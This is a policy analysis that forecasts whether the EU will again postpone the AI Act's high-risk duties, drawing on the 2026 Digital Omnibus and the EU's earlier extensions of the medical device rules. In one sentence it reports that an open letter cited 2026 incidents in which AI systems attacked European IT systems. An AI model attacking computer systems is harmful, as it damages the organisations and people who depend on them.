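# Will the EU AI Act be delayed again? Forecasting from past EU regulatory delays

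## The AI Act's application dates and what counts as a delay

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended and adopted it. It became law when it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply only from later dates, called application dates. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, and the first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and to 2 August 2028 for another.

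The EU could move the dates again. How likely that is depends partly on what counts as a delay, because people use the word for at least five different events, and only one of them changes when the duties become binding.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and "nudification" apps, and does not regulate minimal-risk systems. Makers of limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, for example by marking AI-generated images. Companies may sell high-risk systems only after meeting a long list of requirements.

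An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams, rating borrowers or identifying people by their faces at a distance. The second is through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product that one of those laws covers, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that product before it is sold.

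The requirements are much the same on both routes. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Risk management is also required. The maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, would have to examine its training data for bias, write a technical file, build in logging, and design the tool so that a recruiter can overrule it.

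These requirements are general. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, but doesn't specify what error rate that would be for a CV-sorting tool. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations (for AI, CEN and CENELEC) to write technical documents that show one way of meeting the legal requirements. Under Article 40, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary. A company can prove compliance in another way, but it then has to work out for itself what the law means and hope that the authorities agree.

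Who carries out the conformity assessment, the check required before sale, depends on the system. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. Providers of biometric systems, covered by point 1, may choose self-assessment if they have fully applied harmonised standards, and otherwise must go to a notified body, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing and certification firm, that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments. For AI in Annex I products, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the law governing the product, which then also covers the AI requirements.

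Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The Commission can write common specifications itself as a substitute for standards. If neither is available, more products have to wait for a notified body.

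### The timetable before and after July 2026

The legislators deliberately staggered the original dates. They wanted the bans early because the practices concerned posed an "unacceptable risk", according to the European Commission's *Recital 179*. They also wanted supervisors and assessment bodies to be working before companies needed them, a point that Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 179* develops. Member states therefore had to have their national authorities in place by 2 August 2025, as the European Commission reminded them in *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025). High-risk systems in regulated products got a year more than the listed uses.

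The original dates below come from the Act as adopted, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces that timetable. The amended dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal.

| What starts | Original date | Amended date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; general provisions | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
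| Rules for general-purpose AI models; authorities and notified bodies; most penalties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| General application date, including content marking for new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Content marking for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | No date | 2 December 2026 | New |
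| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) available to each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |

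The last row concerns public bodies and their suppliers. They originally had four years between the start of the Annex III duties and the deadline for older systems to comply. They now have two years and eight months, because only the start date moved later.

The amending law also sets the Commission several deadlines. It must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt acts specifying where product law already protects people equally well, so that AI Act duties can be reduced. Guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III duties begin. Notified bodies under existing product laws that want to assess AI must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amending law sets no date for the harmonised standards, but it says that support measures should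 be ready "in due time".

According to the Official Journal, which is the authoritative source, Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The two institutions signed the law on 8 July, the Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives a different adoption date, 29 May 2026.

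### The conditional start that the legislators dropped

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025, would have made the start of the high-risk duties more flexible. The duties would have applied to Annex III systems six months, and to Annex I systems twelve months, after the Commission formally decided that companies had adequate support for complying. That support could include harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission would have had some room to judge when enough was available. If no decision came, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

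If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 March 2027, the Annex III duties would have begun six months later, on 1 September 2027, and the Annex I duties twelve months later, on 1 March 2028. A decision on 1 September 2027 would have had no effect, because both periods would have ended after their cut-off dates in December 2027 and August 2028. To bring the start forward, the decision would have had to come before 2 June 2027 for Annex III and before 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

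The mechanism could have produced an earlier start than the one now in law, but never a later one. In the negotiations of spring 2026, Parliament and Council replaced it with fixed delays, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, and they chose the Commission's outer limits as the dates. This gave companies the longest postponement on offer. The dates no longer depend on whether the standards are ready, so if the standards are late, the duties will still start unless the Commission proposes another amendment and Parliament and Council adopt it.

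The legislators' reasons for the new dates bear on whether they would postpone them again. In recital 40 of the European Union's amending law, they cite the late arrival of standards, the late arrival of specifications and guidance that could have stood in for them, and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities". In recital 2, they add that the delays had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". These reasons all concern readiness, and the legislators do not say in either recital that the high-risk duties are wrong in themselves. A company facing December 2027 without standards could make almost the same argument for another delay.

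But Recital 40 also states that the Commission should have its support measures in place in time "to avoid further delays in the application" of the Act. This is evidence that the legislators in 2026 intended to avoid another delay, but it does little to protect the dates. Recitals explain a law without creating duties of their own, and a later Parliament and Council can still amend the text.

### Five things that people call a delay

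A **deferral** is a legal act that moves an application date later. The Omnibus deferred both high-risk dates. Article 113 now lists them on separate lines, so anyone can verify a further deferral by checking whether a new regulation has changed either line. A forecast has to specify which date it covers, because the EU could move one without the other.

Moving the application date by 16 months exempts high-risk systems launched during those months, as well as older ones. Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market before its application date is free of the duties until someone significantly changes its design. The Omnibus clarified that one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to cover all later units of the same type and model. A CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, unless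 it is meant for public authorities, in which case the 2030 deadline applies.

A **transition extension** gives products already on the market more time to comply without changing the application date. The nearest case in the Omnibus is the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, although its transition period was new, not extended. The duty began on 2 August 2026 as planned, but providers whose systems were already on sale had until 2 December. The legislators chose this date over the later one the European Commission had proposed, 2 February 2027.

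The legislators can also **remove a sector** from the rules. In the Omnibus, they moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must instead write comparable requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. This may be a relief to machine builders, but it didn't change any date in the AI Act, so it should be recorded as a change in who is covered, separately from delays.

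**Late preparatory work** means that standards, guidance, authorities or assessment bodies are not ready on time. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. Such delays do not directly change the law, but they make compliance harder, and in 2026 they were the argument for a deferral.

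**Non-enforcement** is the hardest to observe. The duties are binding, but no authority acts against those who ignore them. The Omnibus contains no example, though the original timetable included short periods of something similar. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the penalties for breaking them applied only from 2 August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models likewise had duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. A company that ignores its duties during such a period is still breaking the law, and according to recital 179, the early bans were expected to affect civil cases even before the supervisors were ready. Deferring the duties would remove that legal risk as well.

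Slippage is the collective term for deferral, transition extension, late preparatory work and non-enforcement. Sector removal falls outside it.

To see how each would count, suppose a company already sells X-ray software and plans to launch a new version in autumn 2028. The software is a medical device that must be assessed by a notified body, so its high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. A forecaster has asked whether the EU will postpone the Annex I duties beyond that date.

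| What happens | Effect on the company | Postponed? | Slippage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new regulation changes the date to 2 August 2029 | It can launch the new software without meeting the high-risk duties | Yes, by 12 months | Yes |
| The date stays, but makers may redesign older products until August 2029 without triggering the duties | The new software must comply; the older version gains a year | No | Yes |
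| Medical devices move to the same part of Annex I as machinery | It must meet whatever AI requirements medical device law comes to contain | No | No |
| The Official Journal has not cited the standards by August 2028 | It must comply without a presumption of conformity | No | Yes |
| The national authority has nobody to inspect AI products | It must comply, with little risk of a fine | No | Yes |

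The definition of delay can change the result considerably. Under the broad definition, the AI Act was delayed in April 2025, when CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, but under the narrow one it was not delayed until its high-risk dates changed on 27 July 2026, about fifteen months later. A forecaster who counts every kind of slippage in older EU laws to predict a deferral of the AI Act will greatly overestimate its probability.

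## Three forecasts: another postponement, dates that hold, or narrower rules

A second delay, narrowly defined, means that the EU adopts a new regulation postponing 2 December 2027, 2 August 2028 or both. Some people expect the dates to move again, some expect them to hold, and others expect them to hold while the EU removes sectors or duties from the rules.

In most public statements on the subject, company executives say what they want, trade unionists say what they fear, and Commission officials describe the law as it stands, rather than predicting what will happen. These statements are still evidence, because a lobby's wish can become a Commission proposal. Each view also rests on an argument, and one of its premises can be wrong even if the others are right.

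### The dates will move again

The problems that caused the first postponement remain. Five weeks after the amended law took effect, Vera Lúcia Raposo reported in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards and that few notified bodies could assess one product under several EU laws. Raposo wrote that a provider who could not comply because a standard was missing would "possibly still be waiting" for it when the new date came.

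Raposo argues that the Act is badly designed and that postponing its dates does not fix the design, but neither predicts nor asks for a second postponement. The standards, for example, have to serve healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one field may be nearly useless in another. If Raposo is right, companies could still have good reason to complain in 2027 even if every standard arrived on time.

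The other half of the case is that a legislature that has given in once invites new requests. Euronews (2025) reported that the heads of over 40 European firms, including Siemens, ASML, Mistral AI and Philips, called that year for a two-year "clock-stop". They got 16 months at most. Drawing on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that businesses were still dissatisfied in July 2026. Martynas Barysas of the lobby group BusinessEurope said in the article that the reduction of burdens was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. His remark was about the EU's whole simplification programme, around a dozen bills since February 2025, so it is a sign of continuing pressure but not a request for new AI Act dates.

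In August 2025, before the Commission had proposed anything, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* that the prospect of a delay had left companies in limbo and "opened space" for the Act's opponents to lobby for changes. The same could happen in 2027. Companies that expect more time have a reason to put off their compliance work, and those that do will have real difficulties to report as the deadline approaches.

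The argument runs as follows:

1. Standards, assessment bodies or national authorities will still be incomplete in 2027.
2. Companies will point to the gaps and ask for more time.
3. The Commission, Parliament and Council will again respond by moving the dates. (Weakest premise.)
4. They will finish before the duties begin.

Conclusion: at least one of the two dates will move.

The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that legislators will agree to a delay because they are asked for one. They did accept this reasoning in 2026, but they also refused to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, and wrote that they wanted to avoid further delays. Companies can also get help without another delay, since the Commission can write common specifications and supervisors can be lenient with companies in the first months.

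Caroli (2025), who took part in Parliament's negotiations on the original Act, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the member states' delays mattered more than the late standards, because the duties can start without standards but nobody can enforce them without national authorities. A government that asked for more time because its authorities were not ready would be admitting that it was late itself, although this embarrassment did not prevent the first postponement.

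Caroli also thought the Commission's original proposal gave companies a perverse incentive to slow the standards down, because early standards could have brought the duties forward. Fixed dates removed that direct incentive, but an indirect one remains as long as companies believe that lawmakers would amend the Act in their favor again if the standards were not ready.

### The dates will hold

Official statements suggest that the dates will hold. The European Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (7 May 2026) that the deal "sets a clear implementation timeline". The European Parliamentary Research Service wrote in October that the Act "will take full effect in 2028". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

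These statements either describe current law or make promises, and neither kind helped much with prediction last time. On 12 November 2025 Euronews reported that Virkkunen was "very committed to the main principles" of the Act. A week later the Commission proposed the postponement. The two were consistent, because an official can keep a law's principles and still move its dates.

Preparatory work is slightly better evidence. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use Annex III systems will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they put a system into use. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment and asked for comments by 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The national standards body Danish Standards reported in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) that work on the AI standards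 was continuing despite the postponement, and the European standards bodies have since delivered the first standard. This work makes the dates easier to keep, but it is weaker evidence of whether the Commission means to keep them, since the Commission would also need the template after a deferral.

Many people want the dates to hold, or at least want the Act enforced. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules on frontier AI in full, citing incidents in 2026 in which AI systems had attacked European IT systems. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), written during the negotiations over the first postponement, sets out critics' objection that a later start could leave some sensitive systems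 outside the Act permanently. A second postponement would add to the number of such systems.

As an argument:

1. The duties will begin on the listed dates unless the Commission proposes a change and Parliament and Council adopt it.
2. By then standards, guidance and authorities will be far enough along that the three institutions see no need to act.
3. The incidents of 2026 have made a postponement politically costly. (Weakest premise.)

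Conclusion: both dates will stay where they are.

The first premise is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original dates were also fixed and the legislators moved them anyway. The default still matters, because the duties begin if negotiations stall or if the Commission is busy with other laws and proposes nothing.

The third premise is the weakest because the incidents and the high-risk dates concern different parts of the Act. The Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose models, and the open letter is about the rules for such models, which already apply. A government could support heavy fines for a model developer and still vote to give makers of hiring software another year. The incidents make another delay of the high-risk dates less likely only if politicians come to see any loosening of the Act as a risk to themselves.

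The dates could also formally hold but have little effect if enforcement is weak. In October, Uuk reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

### The dates will stand, but the rules will cover less

Of the three outcomes, narrower rules come closest to a declared plan. According to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, a notice of 4 November 2026, Virkkunen intends to pursue a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of the EU's digital legislation, both cross-industry and sector-specific. Virkkunen is in a position to act on this intention, but the notice does not mention the high-risk rules.

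Legislators have already narrowed the rules once. They moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach and clarified the definition of "safety component", the term that brings much industrial AI into the high-risk tier. The definition now excludes AI used only for convenience, optimisation or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health or safety, as Philip Haynes explains in *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), an article for ALFIE, a research project on the Act. Haynes also reports that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, believed too much regulation was impeding industrial uses of AI.

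Opponents take the prospect of further cuts seriously. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could remove systems such as a forklift truck's AI that is supposed to detect a person and brake from the high-risk category. This is a fear, but the route they describe is practical because changing a definition can exclude whole classes of product without changing the application dates.

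The Commission's "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of its digital laws, will be another opportunity for changes. The Commission plans to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the review as the second step of a simplification programme whose first step included the Omnibus. In early responses summarised in the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* (2026), many businesses want lighter duties and "once-only" compliance, while civil society groups want clear guidance and effective enforcement.

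The premises are these:

1. Manufacturers object above all that the AI Act duplicates product law, and a later date would not cure that.
2. The Commission can remove the duplication, through the fitness check and through the acts it must adopt by 2 August 2027 on where product law already protects people equally well.
3. Relief of this kind will take the place of a postponement. (Weakest premise.)

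Conclusion: the dates will stand, but fewer systems will face the full duties.

In 2026 industry got looser rules as well as a postponement. On the day of the May deal, Glismann and Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the negotiators had weakened some rules for industry and also pushed them back considerably. Some companies wanted both. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* names Siemens and ASML, along with Merz, among those who lobbied for the machinery exemption, and both companies had joined the call for a two-year clock-stop.

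The argument also fits the August 2028 date much better than the December 2027 one. Product law covers the Annex I systems, whose duties begin in August 2028, but not a CV-sorting tool, whose maker faces duties from December 2027. To reduce that maker's burden, the EU would have to remove hiring from the list of high-risk uses or lighten the duties, and it could hardly present either step as removing duplication. A bill that follows the fitness check could also combine simplification with a postponement, as the Omnibus did.

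### Four questions on which the views part

1. Which past cases are comparable? The EU has given makers of medical devices extra time more than once, and a forecaster who takes those rules as the model will expect the AI Act's dates to move again. The lawyer Maria Aholainen, by contrast, calls the Omnibus "exceptional in nature" in Aholainen, in *Updates to the AI Act and Product Liability Directive* (2026), because it amended duties that had not yet begun to apply. If it really was exceptional, older laws are a poor guide. If the EU has often moved dates before they arrived, they are a better one.

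2. Will the technical standards be ready? If they are, those who want more time lose their best argument. If they aren't, much depends on whether legislators accept Caroli's point that the duties can start without them.

3. Will the assessment bodies be ready? Hanane Taidi, who heads TIC Council, the association of independent testing and certification companies, said in remarks published by Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Until those authorities exist, assessment bodies "cannot be notified". Since most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, a shortage of assessment bodies is a stronger reason to move the 2028 date than the 2027 one.

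4. Would a majority vote for a delay in time? Parliament adopted the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament (2026). That is a large majority, but members were voting on a package that also banned "nudification" apps, so the result overstates support for delay alone. The dates themselves caused little trouble. When talks stalled in the spring, the negotiators had already agreed on 2 December 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals. Timing is harder to judge. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace the Commission would have to propose a new Annex III date by late March 2027. But Caroli thought that an amendment confined to the dates could pass in as little as a couple of months, and Inside Global Tech's *European Commission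 hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) also pointed to recent precedent for a simple law that stops the clock. On that timetable the Commission could wait until September 2027.

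## How the medical device rules were postponed

Between 2020 and 2024 the EU passed four laws that gave makers of medical devices or laboratory tests more time to comply with new rules. These laws give some support to the view that the AI Act's dates will move again, because legislators in both fields said that the organisations that companies depended on were not ready. But only one of the four laws moved an application date, and the EU passed it in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

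The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (2017/746) covers laboratory tests, such as those for HIV. Both replaced older directives, required stronger clinical evidence and tightened the checks by notified bodies. They also apply to products already on sale, whereas the AI Act exempts most older systems. A manufacturer with an old certificate for a hip implant could keep selling the implant only until a transition period ended, and then needed a new certificate. Each law therefore has an application date for new products and later deadlines for old ones.

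### One deferral and three extensions

The Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from 26 May 2020. In a press release of 3 April, *Commission postpones application of the Medical Devices Regulation* (2020), the European Commission proposed a one-year deferral so that governments, hospitals and companies could "prioritise the fight against the coronavirus pandemic". According to Simmons & Simmons' *The EU Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has been postponed* (2020), Parliament adopted its position on 17 April, the Council decided on 22 April and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 April, three weeks after the proposal. Manufacturers did not have to do anything to qualify for the deferral.

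The legislators kept the end of the transition at 26 May 2024, so older devices had three years after the application date instead of four. The European Commission (2020) noted when the deferral passed that the application date for laboratory tests also remained unchanged, at 26 May 2022.

The EU kept that date in 2022 as well, but gave existing tests more time to comply. Many had never needed a notified body under the old directive, and their makers would have had to obtain certificates by 26 May 2022. Regulation 2022/112 gave them until May 2025, 2026 or 2027, with the least time for the riskiest tests. Tests that already had certificates got one more year. For existing tests, this had much the same effect as a deferral, but new tests still had to comply from May 2022. The stated reason was again the pandemic, according to the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023).

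By then device makers were asking for more time too. Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission* described "an intense year of lobbying" by the industry before ministers backed urgent action. The Commission proposed an extension in January 2023, Parliament chose an accelerated procedure, and the law took effect on 20 March, 14 months before the old certificates would have run out. In the recitals, the legislators wrote that notified bodies had too little capacity and manufacturers were "not sufficiently prepared", which put hospitals at risk of running short of devices.

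According to the Dutch health inspectorate, IGJ, the new end date is 31 December 2027 for class III devices, the riskiest, and for most implants in the class below. For other devices, it is 31 December 2028. Custom-made class III devices got only until 26 May 2026.

This time the extension came with conditions, which DQS's *Regulation (EU) 2023/607* sets out. A manufacturer had to have a quality management system that met the new rules and formally apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024, then have a signed agreement with that body by 26 September 2024. The device also had to keep meeting the old directive, undergo no significant change in design or purpose, and pose no unacceptable risk to patients. A company that did nothing got no extra time beyond its old certificate's original expiry date.

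In 2024 the legislators extended the transition for laboratory tests again. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) states that notified bodies still lacked capacity and that the numbers of applications and certificates did not point to a smooth transition. The legislators were most worried about shortages of the highest-risk tests, because the transition period for those tests would end in May 2025. The extension came with conditions similar to those of 2023. For example, makers of the highest-risk tests, and of tests with old certificates, had to sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2025. The legislators also added a requirement that manufacturers tell the authorities, normally six months ahead, if they expect to stop supplying a product and this could seriously harm patients.

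| Law | Proposed | Signed | What moved | Extra time | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/561 | 3 April 2020 | 23 April 2020 | Application date for devices, to 26 May 2021 | 12 months | Pandemic |
| 2022/112 | 14 October 2021 | 25 January 2022 | End of transition for tests, to May 2025, 2026 or 2027 | 12 months for old certificates; 36 to 60 for tests new to notified bodies | Pandemic |
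| 2023/607 | 6 January 2023 | 15 March 2023 | End of transition for devices, to December 2027 or 2028 | 43 or 55 months | Capacity, unprepared makers, shortages |
| 2024/1860 | 23 January 2024 | 13 June 2024 | End of transition for tests, to December 2027, 2028 or 2029 | 31 months | Capacity, slow progress, shortages |

Under the narrow definition of delay, this record contains one deferral, of 12 months. The three transition extensions were mostly much longer, so an average of all four would not accurately describe either the deferral or the extensions.

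### A database that delayed its own rules

The device laws also contain a delay that needed no amendment. Both laws require manufacturers to register products in EUDAMED, a European database made up of seven connected electronic systems. The legislators set these duties to begin only after the Commission had verified that the full database worked and had published a notice.

By the time of the 2024 law, the Commission had finished four of the seven systems and expected to finish two more that year. The last one, for clinical studies, was far behind because it was technically complex. Since the duties depended on the whole database, this delay also kept the finished systems from becoming compulsory. The legislators therefore changed the law so that the duties for each system begin six months after the Commission declares that system functional. The first four became compulsory in May 2026,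 six years after the original application date for devices.

Something similar could have happened to the AI Act if legislators had tied its start to the arrival of standards without setting a final date.

### How the queue for certificates built up

The argument about capacity relies on surveys of notified bodies. The Commission ran them from February 2021 to October 2022, when a team led by the Austrian National Public Health Institute took over on its behalf. The team asked for basic figures monthly at first, then every two months, and for more detail every four months. It followed up on late replies, and in the latest round, with data to 28 February 2026, it counted all 53 designated bodies as having responded. The institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports the results.

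The table below combines these surveys with the counts of designated bodies in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. Applications and certificates are running totals as of October each year, except for 2020, which uses February 2021 figures, and 2021, which uses September figures.

| Year | Bodies for devices | Device applications | Device certificates | Bodies for tests | Test applications | Test certificates |
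|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 | 4 | 249 | 7 |
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 | 6 | 512 | 31 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 7 | 822 | 268 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12 | 1,479 | 639 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 13 | 2,200 | 1,273 |
| 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 19 | 3,304 | 2,192 |

Subtracting certificates from applications would overstate the queue. The applications include refused and withdrawn ones, and 9,724 of the device applications filed by February 2026 were only for changes to existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates. A few notified bodies have changed how they count, which is why the total for device applications fell slightly, to 32,898, between October 2025 and February 2026.

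Even so, the 2022 shortfall was too large to be explained by how certificates are counted. When the Commission proposed the 2023 extension, about 21,000 old device certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. Notified bodies had issued 921 new ones in the six months to October 2022, or about 150 a month. At that pace, they would have issued about 2,900 more by May 2024, for a total of about 4,900. They sped up and reached 8,900 by June 2024, but that was still less than half the number needed if each old certificate required one new one.

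Certificates also take a long time to obtain. In the February 2026 survey, 62% of the bodies that had issued quality management system certificates said a new one took 13 to 18 months from the signed agreement. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 51% reported 13 to 18 months and 41% reported longer. To be fairly sure of having a certificate by May 2024, a manufacturer needed a signed agreement by the autumn of 2022.

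Manufacturers were responsible for some of that time. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), a summary of an earlier round of the survey, reports that on average the file was with the manufacturer for 58% of the process and with the notified body for 42%. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 notified bodies for devices said more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

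The reasons notified bodies gave for refusing applications also suggest that limited capacity was only part of the problem, and that legislators were right in 2023 to mention unprepared manufacturers as well. By February 2026 the bodies had refused 989 device applications, about 3% of the total. Lack of resources made up only around 6% of the reasons they gave, compared with 30% for applications outside the body's remit and 25% for incomplete applications. These figures may understate the capacity problem, because an overloaded body can turn a manufacturer away before it submits an application.

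### The pandemic explains less than the shortage of capacity

These delays are much more useful for forecasting the AI Act if they happened because the certification system was too small and too slow. Delays caused by the pandemic would be of little use, because nothing comparable is holding up AI standards.

The pandemic explains the 2020 deferral well. The Commission acted within weeks of the outbreak, and the one-year deferral fits a temporary emergency. Capacity was already poor, with 18 notified bodies at the end of that year. But if legislators had been worried mainly about capacity, they would also have had reason to help the makers of older devices, whose certificates were due to expire in 2024, and they left that date unchanged. Nobody can know whether the industry would have won a deferral in 2020 without the virus, but the low number of notified bodies makes it quite possible.

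Either the pandemic or a shortage of notified bodies could explain the 2022 extension. The legislators blamed the pandemic, but the two causes are hard to separate because the pandemic may have slowed the inspections that an organisation must pass to become a notified body. Notified bodies had issued only 31 certificates for laboratory tests by September 2021, eight months before the rules were due to apply. With so few certificates, an extension would probably have been necessary even without the pandemic.

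The pandemic does not directly explain the extensions of 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the legislators cited capacity, preparation and shortages as their reasons for acting again, and mentioned the pandemic only when describing the earlier laws. A further 43 or 55 months would also be an odd response to a disruption that was largely over.

A shortage of capacity, made worse by unprepared manufacturers, can explain three of the four laws. Only the deferral needs the pandemic to explain it. This is mixed evidence on whether the AI Act will be delayed again. The EU has repeatedly given companies more time because an assessment system was not ready, even without an emergency, but it moved an application date in the two device regulations only once, during an emergency.

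### Did extra time lead manufacturers to apply later?

If companies expect an extension, they may put off the work and so make the extension necessary. The surveys provide a partial test of this, because the 2023 law set a clear application deadline of 26 May 2024.

Many companies evidently waited until they had to act. Manufacturers filed 1,336 device applications in January and February 2024, 2,849 in March and April, 2,944 in May and June, and then only 818 in July and August. The deadline for signing agreements with notified bodies was in September 2024. Manufacturers signed 1,334 agreements in September and October, but only 303 in the first two months of 2025.

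This shows that manufacturers respond to deadlines, but not that the extension made them late. Many were late before anyone had formally proposed it. Notified bodies had received only 8,120 applications by October 2022, when a company needed to be well under way to have its certificate by May 2024. Some companies may have been counting on the lobbying to succeed, but the surveys did not cover motives.

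Manufacturers of laboratory tests filed about 29 applications a month in the 14 months to April 2022, around the time of the first extension, and about 45 a month in the following 22 months. The rise makes it hard to argue that companies simply stopped working after the extension, but it does not prove that the extension did no harm, because the number of notified bodies was growing too.

The conditions probably limited the damage. In 2023 the legislators made the date on which old certificates would have expired the deadline for manufacturers to apply. A manufacturer could therefore apply perhaps a year and a half later than under the original timetable, but not the full 43 or 55 months later.

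However, manufacturers can apply before their documentation is complete, and later figures suggest that much of the work has moved closer to the new deadlines. Team-NB's members issued about 4,800 device certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025. Their assessment staff fell by 8% in 2025 and their outside contractors by 21%, the first such decline in over ten years. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, attributes the cuts to a reduced workload. Organisations with more work than they could handle would be unlikely to cut staff, so by 2025 the main constraint seems to have been manufacturers who had signed agreements but had not sent in complete documentation.

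A company whose class III device enters assessment in December 2026 has about 13 months until its extension ends on 31 December 2027, which is at the bottom of the range of assessment times that most notified bodies report. Another rush is therefore likely in 2027, and manufacturers may well ask for more time. Their request would reach the Commission while AI companies were making their own case for a delay, since the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, four weeks before the device deadline.

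### From more time to easier rules

The European Commission, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December 2025, now calls repeated extensions "only a short-term solution" that left the structural problems in place. Parliament had asked for a rewrite of the rules in its October 2024 resolution, *Urgent need to revise the medical devices regulation* (2024), three months after the last extension took effect.

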